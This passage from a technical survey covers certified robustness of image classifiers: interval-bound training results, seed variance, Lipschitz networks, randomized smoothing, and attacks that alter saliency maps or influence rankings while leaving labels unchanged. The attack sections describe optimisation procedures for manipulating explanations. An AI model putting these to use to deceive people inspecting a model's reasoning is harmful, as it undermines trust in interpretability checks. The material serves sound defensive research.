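| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| CC-IBP | De Palma | 79.83% / 63.51% | 54.13% / 34.89% |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.59% / 64.43% | 55.18% / 35.05% |
| SortNet | earlier work, cited by De Palma | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% |

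At 2/255, the standard network from the 2026 contest benchmark had an even higher certified accuracy, 66.04%. At 8/255, the newest methods for ReLU networks certify no more images than well-tuned interval training, a method from the late 2010s, but their ordinary accuracy is a few points higher.

A better verifier would hardly help at 8/255, where CC-Dist classifies 36.40% of the images correctly under attack, only 1.35 points above its certified accuracy. The network is not robust on the rest. At 2/255, the gap is about 6 points. SortNet is the exception at 8/255. Its units cannot magnify a change measured in the ℓ∞ norm, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this radius.

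### Tuning and random seeds

Kaulen and colleagues argue that published comparisons of certified training are unreliable. Every method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, but papers usually report one setting, often tuned by hand. A new method can appear better because its developers tuned it more carefully or chose a different balance between the two accuracies.

They compared whole ranges of settings instead. For each method, an automatic search tried 300 combinations and kept those that no other combination beat on both ordinary and certified accuracy. The search estimated certified accuracy with fast, incomplete verifiers, and α,β-CROWN then checked a selection of the best networks for up to 1,000 seconds per image. For nearly every published result, they found a setting that did better. CROWN-IBP gained almost 6 points of ordinary accuracy at 2/255 over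 its best published result. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, MTL-IBP's ordinary accuracy rose from 35.97% to 39.75% and its certified accuracy from 27.73% to 30.67%.

No method was best in every setting. At 2/255, SABR did best when ordinary accuracy mattered more, while MTL-IBP reached slightly higher certified accuracy. At 8/255, each of the four methods, including plain interval bounds, was best for some balance of ordinary and certified accuracy.

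A more serious problem is that researchers commonly choose settings using the test images. De Palma did so, as did Kaulen and colleagues in their main experiments, to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. When they instead set aside a fifth of the training images for tuning, results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always at 8/255. The figures in the table above therefore somewhat overstate performance on new images.

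The random seed, a number that determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training images, can also affect the results. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds, and stopped training each one when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every network, with five minutes per image. They repeated the experiment with images of the surface of Mars, which the networks classified by whether frost was visible.

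| Dataset | ε | Mean certified share | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The MNIST networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, yet the most and least certifiable networks were 83 points apart. When Le and Cao split the 100 images in half, the networks' results on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.966, so the choice of images does not explain the differences. On the Mars images, the correlation fell as low as 0.31, which is not very surprising because a spread of 6 points amounts to only three images in a half of 50.

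Le and Cao compare these spreads with the gains in 11 papers on certified robustness. Each paper's largest gain is between 2.04 and 9.85 points, and none of the papers gives confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that the published improvements are unconvincing.

That conclusion does not follow for certified training, because their networks had ordinary training. Ordinary training does not control the distance to the nearest adversarial example or the tightness of the bounds, so both can vary from seed to seed, whereas certified training acts on them directly. Kaulen and colleagues retrained their networks with three seeds and found a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points. De Palma's 95% confidence intervals for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 are at most ±0.7 points. All 11 gains are larger than these figures, but the figures may not hold for some of the papers, which use quite different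 methods.

Random seeds matter for smaller differences. CC-Dist's advantage over CC-IBP in certified accuracy is 0.92 points at 2/255, where the confidence intervals don't overlap, but only 0.16 points at 8/255, which is well within the noise. Anyone who certifies an ordinary network needs to test that particular network, since another with the same design and accuracy may be far easier or harder to certify.

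### A certificate from the margin alone

The layers of a Lipschitz network limit how much a change in the input can change the scores. The margin at the original image is therefore enough to compute a safe radius, without a verifier that searches the ball around that image.

Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the score vector, with all distances in ℓ2. If moving an image by a distance r changes the winning score by u and a rival's score by v, the margin over that rival changes by u − v.

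1. The identity (u − v)² = 2(u² + v²) − (u + v)² implies that (u − v)² ≤ 2(u² + v²).
2. The whole vector of scores moves by at most L·r, so u² + v² ≤ (L·r)².
3. The margin therefore falls by at most √2·L·r.

The label cannot change while this is less than the margin, which gives the certificate:

radius = margin / (√2 · L)

Brau and colleagues illustrate it with two classifiers and one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The network's Lipschitz constant must therefore be at least 10.2 / (√2 × 0.07), or about 103. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 around the same image, which requires a margin of only 0.34. A large margin alone does not imply robustness, because multiplying all the scores by 100 multiplies both the margin and L by 100 and leaves the radius unchanged.

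The Lipschitz constant L also limits how much any score can change per unit of distance, which a label certificate does not. This bounds the values in a gradient map, but the map can still highlight different pixels for a nearby image because the gradient can change direction abruptly.

### Orthogonal layers

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants. For ordinary networks, this product is usually far too large to be useful. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged and have a constant of 1. With ten such pairs, the product exceeds a million, and the certified radius is less than a millionth of what the true constant would give.

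Orthogonal layers avoid this. A matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. Then ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖², so the layer can rotate or reflect its input but not stretch or shrink it. A composition of any number of orthogonal layers therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Dividing an ordinary matrix by its largest stretching factor would also prevent magnification, but it would shrink changes in most other directions. After many layers, little would remain of the differences between classes, and the margins would be tiny.

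The ReLU also erases differences between negative inputs, since it turns both −1 and −2 into 0. Many Lipschitz networks therefore use other activation functions, such as GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups, so (3, 5) becomes (5, 3) and no value is lost.

Ordinary gradient descent would soon make the matrices non-orthogonal. One remedy adds a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and I, which keeps the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Another computes W from unrestricted parameters with a formula whose result is always orthogonal, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. For a 2 × 2 matrix, this produces a rotation by the angle θ₂₁ − θ₁₂. The formula adds computation to every training step. A third approach changes the optimiser so that each step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

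Training must also produce large enough margins. Certifying a radius ε with L = 1 requires a margin above √2·ε, or about 1.41 for ε = 1, and the loss can penalise any shortfall directly. More training images also raise certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points, and researchers often get the extra images from an image generator.

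### Attention and larger networks

The largest modern image classifiers are often transformers, which represent each part of a picture as a list of numbers called a token. For each token, an attention layer takes a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products of pairs of tokens, so how strongly the layer acts on an input depends on the input itself.

A small example shows why no Lipschitz constant exists. Take three tokens with one number each, 0, t and −t, and set all the layer's learned weights to 1. If the first token moves slightly away from 0, its output changes (2t² + 1)/3 times as fast, which is 67 times for t = 10 and 6,667 times for t = 100. Since t has no upper limit, no single constant covers every input. Pixel values are limited, so a constant exists for images, but it can be very large. Replacing the products with squared distances gives a Lipschitz version,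 but its constant increases with the number of tokens. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) combine information from neighbouring positions by shifting some channels one step left, right, up or down, and mix the channels with orthogonal matrices. The network has no attention or convolution. They use shifts because, as they prove, a single-channel convolution with the image's edges wrapped around preserves all distances only if it shifts the image and possibly flips its sign.

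Hu and colleagues' optimiser keeps the matrices orthogonal by multiplying each one by the matrix exponential of a small update. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but for small updates the first few terms of its series are accurate enough. Small errors accumulate, so after each pass through the data the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. The reduced computation let them train networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters, whereas most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million.

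LipNeXt has higher ordinary and certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 is up to 8 points higher, and was still improving as the networks grew. These results are not comparable with the ℓ∞ results for interval training because the norms differ. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 has a radius of about 0.66/255, which is less than one brightness step.

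The formula for the radius is only as reliable as the value of L. The power method, a common way to estimate how much a matrix can stretch a vector, approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early and uses 1.0 when L is really 1.1, a margin of 0.34 appears to guarantee a radius of 0.24, but the true guarantee is 0.22. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in a widely used certifier for Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though many adversarial examples existed within that distance. LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers to save time, so whether its certificates are valid depends on rounding throughout training as well as in the final calculation.

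## Randomized smoothing, which certifies a vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each one, and returns the label with the most votes. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the certified ℓ2 radius within which that label provably stays the same. The method uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works for networks of any size or design. It gave the first certificates on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

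### The theorem

The noise is Gaussian: every input value receives an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The original network is the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to give to a noisy copy. Let pA be the probability of that label and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within the radius

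R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the base classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "panda". All other labels share the remaining 10%, so pB is at most 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If the classifier labels 99% of the copies "panda", the radius is 1.16.

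The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194, which is about 300 times the certified radius of 0.64.

Replacing pB by 1 − pA, as in the example, simplifies the formula to σΦ⁻¹(pA), which gives a certificate only if pA exceeds one half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the full formula can still give one when pA is one half or less. For example, the radius is 0.18 when pA = 0.45, pB = 0.2 and σ = 0.5.

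### Why the worst case is a half-space

The proof works by finding the base classifier that would lose its majority fastest. Changing the image by a distance r moves the centre of the noise cloud by r, but the old and new clouds overlap. The worst base classifier must label 90% of the old cloud "panda" while giving that label to as little of the new cloud as possible. It therefore gives other labels to the remaining 10% of the old cloud, choosing points that are much more likely in the new cloud than in the old one.

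The ratio between those two likelihoods depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the change, and it rises with that distance. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the change, with "panda" on the near side and another label beyond it. For 90% of the old cloud to lie on the near side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.64 away from the image. After a change of length r towards the boundary, the share of "panda" votes is

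Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − r/σ)

This share is 75% at r = 0.3 and 50% at r = 0.64. Any other base classifier that starts with a 90% share keeps at least as large a share at the same r.

Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote probabilities alone, because the classifier could have a flat boundary. Earlier proofs gave smaller radii. Lécuyer and colleagues, who produced the first ImageNet certificates, used inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can affect a published result. The difference is still large on modern networks. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) compares two CIFAR-10 classifiers of the same design, each with about 81% accuracy. At a radius of 0.05, certified accuracy is 51.65% with the privacy-based certificate and 75.75% with the Gaussian one.

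### Sampling and abstention

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues' certification program estimates it. The program classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new ones to count the votes for that label. From that count it computes a lower bound that has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true pA. If 90,000 of the 100,000 votes are for "panda", the lower bound is 0.897 and the radius falls from 0.641 to 0.632. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the radius would be about 0.55. The program abstains if the lower bound is one half or less.

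Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius, about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000. Larger radii therefore require more noise, which makes the picture harder to classify.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, which comes to more than 1,500 hours for 50,000 images. Predicting a label without a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the program abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can exploit abstention, because a change just inside the certified radius may bring the vote so close to even that the program often abstains, although the true majority label is the same.

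The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean images usually does badly on noisy ones and so gets small radii. Cohen and colleagues therefore added noise to the training images.

### Results on ImageNet

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised this to 71.1% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, without training any network. They put a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures, in front of an ordinary classifier. Each noisy copy passes through the diffusion model once, at the setting that matches σ, and the classifier then labels the cleaned picture. The guarantee still holds because the two networks together form a single base classifier, to which the theorem applies.

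Image generators normally remove noise in many small steps, but here a single step worked better than the standard procedure. Each of the usual steps adds a little fresh noise, and the model fills in sharp details that may belong to a different object. A single step gives a blurrier picture that is more faithful to the original. (A newer multi-step procedure that adds no noise did better still in a test on CIFAR-10.)

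The table shows certified accuracy at five ℓ2 radii.

| Method | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained classifier, 2019 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion model and ordinary classifier, 2022 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| One network for denoising and classifying, 2025 | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | – |
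| Diffusion model and retrained classifier, 2025 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The third row comes from Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. They trained a single network to represent a noisy image the same way as the clean one, so it needs no separate denoiser. Certification took 1 minute 41 seconds per image with 100,000 copies, while the diffusion approach took 3 minutes 52 seconds with only 10,000.

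Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report the highest figures in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They searched for noise that the diffusion model removes badly and retrained the classifier on the resulting pictures. Their 74% at a radius of 0.5 is not clearly better than the 71.1% from 2022, because they used only 100 test images and the margin of error is almost 9 points either way. The gains at radii of 1.5 and 3.0 are much larger.

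Differences in set-up can matter even more than the number of images. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported 53.0% at a radius of 1.5 for another diffusion-based method. When Lei and colleagues ran that method with their own choice of classifier and 10,000 copies, they got 28.2%.

No single classifier achieves all the figures in a row, because each radius has its own best noise level. In the 2022 results, the classifier with σ = 0.25 certifies the 71.1% at radius 0.5 but nothing at 1.0. With σ = 1.0, the classifier certifies 29.5% at radius 2.0 but only 50.0% at 0.5. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets the noise level vary between images. One smoothed network sets σ, a second classifies the image with that σ, and the certified radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. This system certified 60.6%, 48.0%, 33.6% and 17.0% of images at radii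 from 0.5 to 2.0. A classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 did slightly better at the first three radii (64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%) but certified nothing at 2.0.

Some papers instead report the average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that this average can be arbitrarily large even for a useless classifier. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" is correct on every image of a cat and robust at every radius. They also find that training methods that raised the average made networks less robust on hard images.

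### Cheaper certificates

Two papers from 2026 try to avoid classifying thousands of noisy copies of each image. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote from the clean image in one pass. It then compares the network's predictions with real votes on a separate set of images, and lowers all later predictions by a fixed amount to allow for errors. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 points of ordinary sampling, and after about 100,000 images the method had saved as much computation as the extra training required. But the stated confidence is an average over images like those in the comparison set, so it may not hold for an image that an attacker has already altered.

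*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) approximates most of the network by a linear function around the image and calculates how noise would spread through it. This was up to 494 times as fast on small devices. The confidence bound covers random sampling from the approximate distribution, so the radius also depends on how well a linear function describes the network under noise, and is not directly comparable with a radius based on real votes.

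### Three limits

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so the base classifier may still have adversarial examples inside the certified ball. The smoothed classifier can be deployed instead, but it is slower and less accurate. In the 2022 experiment, the ordinary classifier was 88.6% accurate on clean ImageNet photographs, compared with 82.8% for the smoothed version at σ = 0.25.

The guarantee is also probabilistic. With a 0.1% chance of error per image, up to 50 of 50,000 certificates could be wrong on average. Lowering the permitted chance of error to one in a million reduces the radius in the "panda" example only from 0.632 to 0.628. The chance of error comes only from the random noise that the program draws, and a correct certificate covers every change in the ball, including the worst one.

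The third and more serious limit is that the changes the theorem can certify form exactly an ℓ2 ball, as Cohen and colleagues proved. Changing each of d input values by up to ε produces a change with an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d, so the radius needed to cover all such changes grows with d. For an ImageNet photograph and ε = 8/255, the required ℓ2 radius is 12.2, about four times the largest radius in the table.

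On CIFAR-10's small images, randomized smoothing certifies nearly as many images as certified training against ℓ∞ changes of 2/255, but far fewer against changes of 8/255. An ℓ2 radius of 0.43 covers every ℓ∞ change of 2/255. Carlini and colleagues' best smoothed classifier certified 65.5% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 66.04% at 2/255 for the best network with certified training. The smoothed classifier was also more accurate (91.2% against 83.54%), but it had been pretrained on a much larger set of images. Covering 8/255 takes a radius of 1.74. Sun, Mao and Vechev's system certified 8.8% of images at 1.75, while certified training reaches about 35% at 8/255.

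Cohen and colleagues respond to the concern about high dimension by arguing that larger versions of a picture tolerate more noise. If each pixel becomes a block of 4 by 4 pixels, averaging the block cuts independent noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large. Because √d also grows by a factor of four, the certified ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Higher resolution alone therefore need not weaken the certificate, but it does not close the gap at 8/255.

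### Smooth scores

Averaging over noise also limits how steep the scores can be. Let h(x) be 1 if the base classifier labels x "panda" and 0 otherwise. The smoothed score s(x) is the average of h(x + η) over Gaussian noise η, and its gradient is

∇s(x) = average of h(x + η) · η / σ²

In any one direction, the average absolute size of η is σ√(2/π), and h is never more than 1, so the slope of s is at most √(2/π)/σ. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves this bound for σ = 1, and *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) proves it for any σ. For σ = 0.5, the bound is 1.6. The true maximum is half that, 0.8, because only noise on one side of the image can add to the slope. The bound holds even though h jumps between 0 and 1.

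A second proof of the robustness theorem uses a related result, that Φ⁻¹(s(x)) has a slope of at most 1/σ. Within a distance r, Φ⁻¹(pA) can therefore fall by at most r/σ and Φ⁻¹(pB) can rise by at most r/σ. The two values cannot meet before r reaches σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), which is the certified radius.

For a gradient map, how quickly the gradient changes matters more. In a ReLU network, the gradient can jump when a ReLU switches on or off. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that every Gaussian-smoothed classifier also has bounded curvature. Differentiating the average a second time shows that the gradient changes by at most about 0.48/σ² times the distance moved. With σ = 0.5, moving the image by 0.1 changes the gradient by at most about 0.19.

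This limits absolute change, whereas most explanations use only the relative importance of pixels. When 99% of the votes agree and σ = 0.5, the bound on Φ⁻¹(s) implies that the gradient's length is at most 0.05. A change of 0.19 could reverse such a gradient, so the curvature limit alone does not keep the ranking of pixels stable, even for an image with a large certified radius. Measuring the gradient also takes a lot of computation, because the 2020 paper's method for estimating its length needs a number of noisy copies proportional to the number of input values.

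## Attacks that change the saliency map and leave the label alone

An attacker can change the explanation of a classifier's prediction without changing the label. Ghorbani and colleagues described such attacks in a 2017 preprint, published in 2019. They tested the attacks on gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each unit's output with its output on a reference image and passes the differences back through the layers to the pixels.

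### How the attack works

Let I(x) be the explanation for an image x, and let D measure how much two explanations differ. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same label for x and x + δ

The attack has three versions, which differ in the choice of D:

- The top-k attack lowers the total score of the k pixels that mattered most in the original map.
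- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass, which is the average position of the pixels weighted by their scores.
- The targeted attack raises the total score of a region that the attacker has picked.

Each attack runs for 300 iterations. In each iteration, the program computes how D changes with each input value, moves each value by half a brightness step in the direction that increases D, and pulls any value that has left the ball back into it. After the last iteration, it picks the image with the largest D from all those along the way that still have the original label.

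This search does not work directly on ReLU networks. The gradient map is made of first derivatives, so the gradient of D depends on the network's second derivatives. A ReLU's slope is 0 or 1, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, and the search has no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced each ReLU with softplus, log(1 + e^z), a smooth approximation. They computed the steps on the smooth network and then tested the resulting images on the original one, where the attack still worked.

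### Results on ImageNet

The main experiment used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and SqueezeNet, a small image classifier. As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues shifted every pixel up or down at random by ε. With this random noise at ε = 8 (out of 255), on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for all three kinds of map. The attacks changed the maps far more than the noise did, and the changes were substantial even at ε = 2. In three examples they show, the attack made the map meaningless while the network became more confident in its label.

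The top-1,000 overlap for random noise overstates how much the maps changed. A photograph of this size has about 50,000 pixels, so the top 1,000 are only 2% of them, and small changes in score can move many pixels in or out of that group. Ghorbani and colleagues observed that noise barely changed the overall shape of the maps. They also found that the shift in the centre of mass, which was largest under the mass-centre attack, matched their visual impression of the change better than top-1,000 overlap or rank correlation did.

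Integrated gradients withstood both noise and attacks best on all three measures. Images from CIFAR-10 were also harder to attack than those from ImageNet.

The experiment did not test images with a robustness certificate, so it does not show that saliency maps can change this much inside a certified ball. SqueezeNet was trained in the ordinary way, and an attack on the label at ε = 8 would probably have succeeded on most of the 512 photographs.

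Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by estimating how the error on a test image would change if a given training image had counted slightly more. They retrained the last layer of a larger network, Inception v3, to tell roses from sunflowers, and attacked 200 test images in a single step. The attack lowered the influence of the three most influential training images. At ε = 8, on average only two of the top five training images stayed in the top five, and the rankings before and after were practically uncorrelated. Random noise of about the same size left a rank correlation of 0.8. In one case the network labelled a flower "sunflower" with more confidence than before, but the most influential training images were now pink and red roses.

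### Why a small change can redirect the gradient

Ghorbani and colleagues trace the fragility of gradient maps to curvature. For a score S and a small change δ,

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which gives the change in each pixel's slope as each other pixel changes. A linear score has H = 0, so its gradient map is the same for every image. Adversarial examples for labels exist even in linear models, but fragile gradient maps need some curvature.

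The simplest curved model is S = g(w·x), where g is a smooth function such as the logistic curve. The slope for pixel i is wᵢg′(w·x), and δ changes it by wᵢ(w·δ)g″(w·x). Dividing the second expression by the first gives the relative change:

(w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If the attacker moves every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ equals ε times the ℓ1 norm of w, the sum of the weights' absolute values. If w has an ℓ2 norm of 1, its ℓ1 norm can be as large as √d, where d is the number of input values. This limit is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 by 224 photograph. The difference is consistent with the finding that CIFAR-10 maps are harder to attack, although the two experiments also used different networks.

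However, this model cannot explain the attacks. The relative change is the same for every pixel, so a map divided by its sum does not change. As Ghorbani and colleagues point out, the direction that changes the gradient most also changes the score fastest, so an attacker could not alter one without the other.

A second layer removes both obstacles. Take

S = v₁g(w₁·x) + v₂g(w₂·x) + …

The gradient is now a weighted sum of the vectors w₁, w₂ and so on, with coefficients v₁g′(w₁·x), v₂g′(w₂·x) and so on. If these vectors are at right angles, moving the image along w₁ changes only the coefficient of w₁, which changes the relative importance of the pixels. The attacker can also hold the score steady by offsetting a rise in one of its terms with a fall in another. Ghorbani and colleagues show that the gradient changes most along one of these vectors, whereas the score changes fastest along a weighted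 sum of them all. With 100 units that contribute equally, the angle between the two directions is about 84°.

They measured this angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, on a network retrained with softplus, and found that the two directions were generally close to perpendicular. Chance would produce the same result, since two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are nearly always within about 3° of a right angle. The result still explains how the attacks succeed, because a step in the direction that changes the map most has little effect on the score.

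### Making the map match a chosen picture

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the new map in advance. With h for the map, hᵗ for the target map and g for the network's output, they used gradient descent to minimise

‖h(x + δ) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²

The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second, with weight γ, keeps the output nearly constant. They too ran the search with softplus and checked the results on the ReLU network.

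"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" tested attacks on six kinds of map, including gradient maps, integrated gradients and three methods that pass relevance scores backwards through the layers. The tests for each kind used VGG-16 and 100 ImageNet photographs, with the map of another random photograph as the target. In one example, a picture of a dog was given the map of a cat. In another, the map spelled out the words "this explanation was manipulated". No label changed, and the median change in the output was about 0.001. Gradient maps were about as easy to manipulate on three other network designs. Integrated gradients had held up best against Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks, but here their manipulated maps also closely matched the targets.

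After their attack, Dombrowski and colleagues measured how similar the perturbed images were to the originals and found the changes hard to see. Because they set no fixed ε, their results do not give a radius within which an attacker can impose an arbitrary map.

Their explanation is geometric. All images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. If the gradient turns sharply as an attacker moves along the surface, the surface must be strongly curved. They prove a bound for networks that use an adjustable softplus, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, which approaches the ReLU as β grows. Let n(p) be the gradient at p divided by its length. If the gradient's length stays above some minimum nearby, two neighbouring images p and q on the surface satisfy

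‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ β · C · d(p, q)

Here λ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood, d is the distance along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. The distance along a curved surface can be much longer than the straight line between two images, so very similar images may have very different maps. The bound grows with β, so it doesn't limit how much a ReLU network's map can change.

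*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the ReLU case more simply by noting that the score is piecewise linear, so the gradient map is constant on each linear piece and jumps between pieces. Suppose a network with two inputs computes the larger of them, as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Moving from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) leaves the score at 1 but changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

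| Activation | Gradient before | Gradient after |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) |

With β = 1 the gradient hardly changes, yet the two pixels still swap ranks.

### Smoothing the map

Dombrowski and colleagues based a defence, β-smoothing, on the bound. The label still comes from the ReLU network, but the map comes from a copy in which softplus, with β around 1, replaces ReLU. On manipulated images, this largely restored the original map. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the maps of noisy copies of the image, had a similar effect but typically needs 10 to 50 copies, while β-smoothing needs one pass. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same map for a network with a single layer, given a suitable noise distribution.

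When they attacked the smoothed maps directly, the results resembled the targets much less than before. However, a smoothed map describes a softened copy of the network rather than the network that chose the label. Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) also found, in *On Smoothed Explanations*, that smoothed maps mainly resist attacks that add something to the pixel values. Combining such an attack with a non-additive change, such as a slight warping of the image, can still manipulate the maps.

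Another option is to make the network itself smoother. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* identifies Lipschitz conditions on a network's gradient that make gradient maps robust. Ghorbani and colleagues had sketched a way to bound the gradient's Lipschitz constant from the weights of each layer, which they called suggestive rather than conclusive. Their derivation is invalid because it assumes that multiplying two functions multiplies their Lipschitz constants. The function x has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but x · x has none, because its slope grows without limit.

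### Which methods are most stable

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, compared seven explanation methods on handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, they searched a small ball around the image for the neighbour with the largest ratio of change in the map to change in the image. They used a black-box search that tried a limited number of neighbours, because many of the methods have no usable gradient.

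All seven methods were sensitive, LIME the most. LIME divides an image into patches of similar pixels, hides random combinations of them, and fits a linear model to the network's responses. In one example, ordinary random noise greatly changed the LIME and occlusion maps, although the predicted probability barely changed. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that methods that query the network on altered inputs are generally less stable than gradient-based ones.

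The search used only 40 evaluations per image for LIME, compared with 200 for the gradient methods. A shorter search tends to miss the worst neighbour and so make a method look more stable, which means the search does not explain LIME's poor result. Smaller differences between methods are less meaningful because the ratio depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score in a map doubles the ratio without making the explanation any less stable.

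Gradient maps were also fragile. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found a nearly identical image with a completely different gradient map. A ResNet classifier gave both images the same label, with a probability of 0.7308 for the original and 0.7307 for the altered image.

### Newer attacks and transformers

Attackers can also tamper with the network or its training data. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists data poisoning, model manipulation and backdoors alongside altered images. A robustness certificate does not protect against such tampering, because it is computed for a fixed network.

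*eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) attacks the image in a single step and needs no gradients. It finds the runner-up class for the image and takes another image that the network assigns to that class with high confidence. It then computes the second image's saliency map, selects the highest-scoring pixel values and blends them faintly into the first image. The attacker only has to see the network's predictions and explanations.

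They tested a convolutional network, ResNet-18, and a transformer, ViT-B16, on ImageNet. The table shows one of their settings, in which the attack blends in the top 10% of positively scored values with a weight of 6%. The change in the map is the sum of all score changes, as a percentage of the original map's total, so it can exceed 100%. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over several reference images.

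| Network | Map | Change from attack | Change from random noise | Change in confidence from attack |
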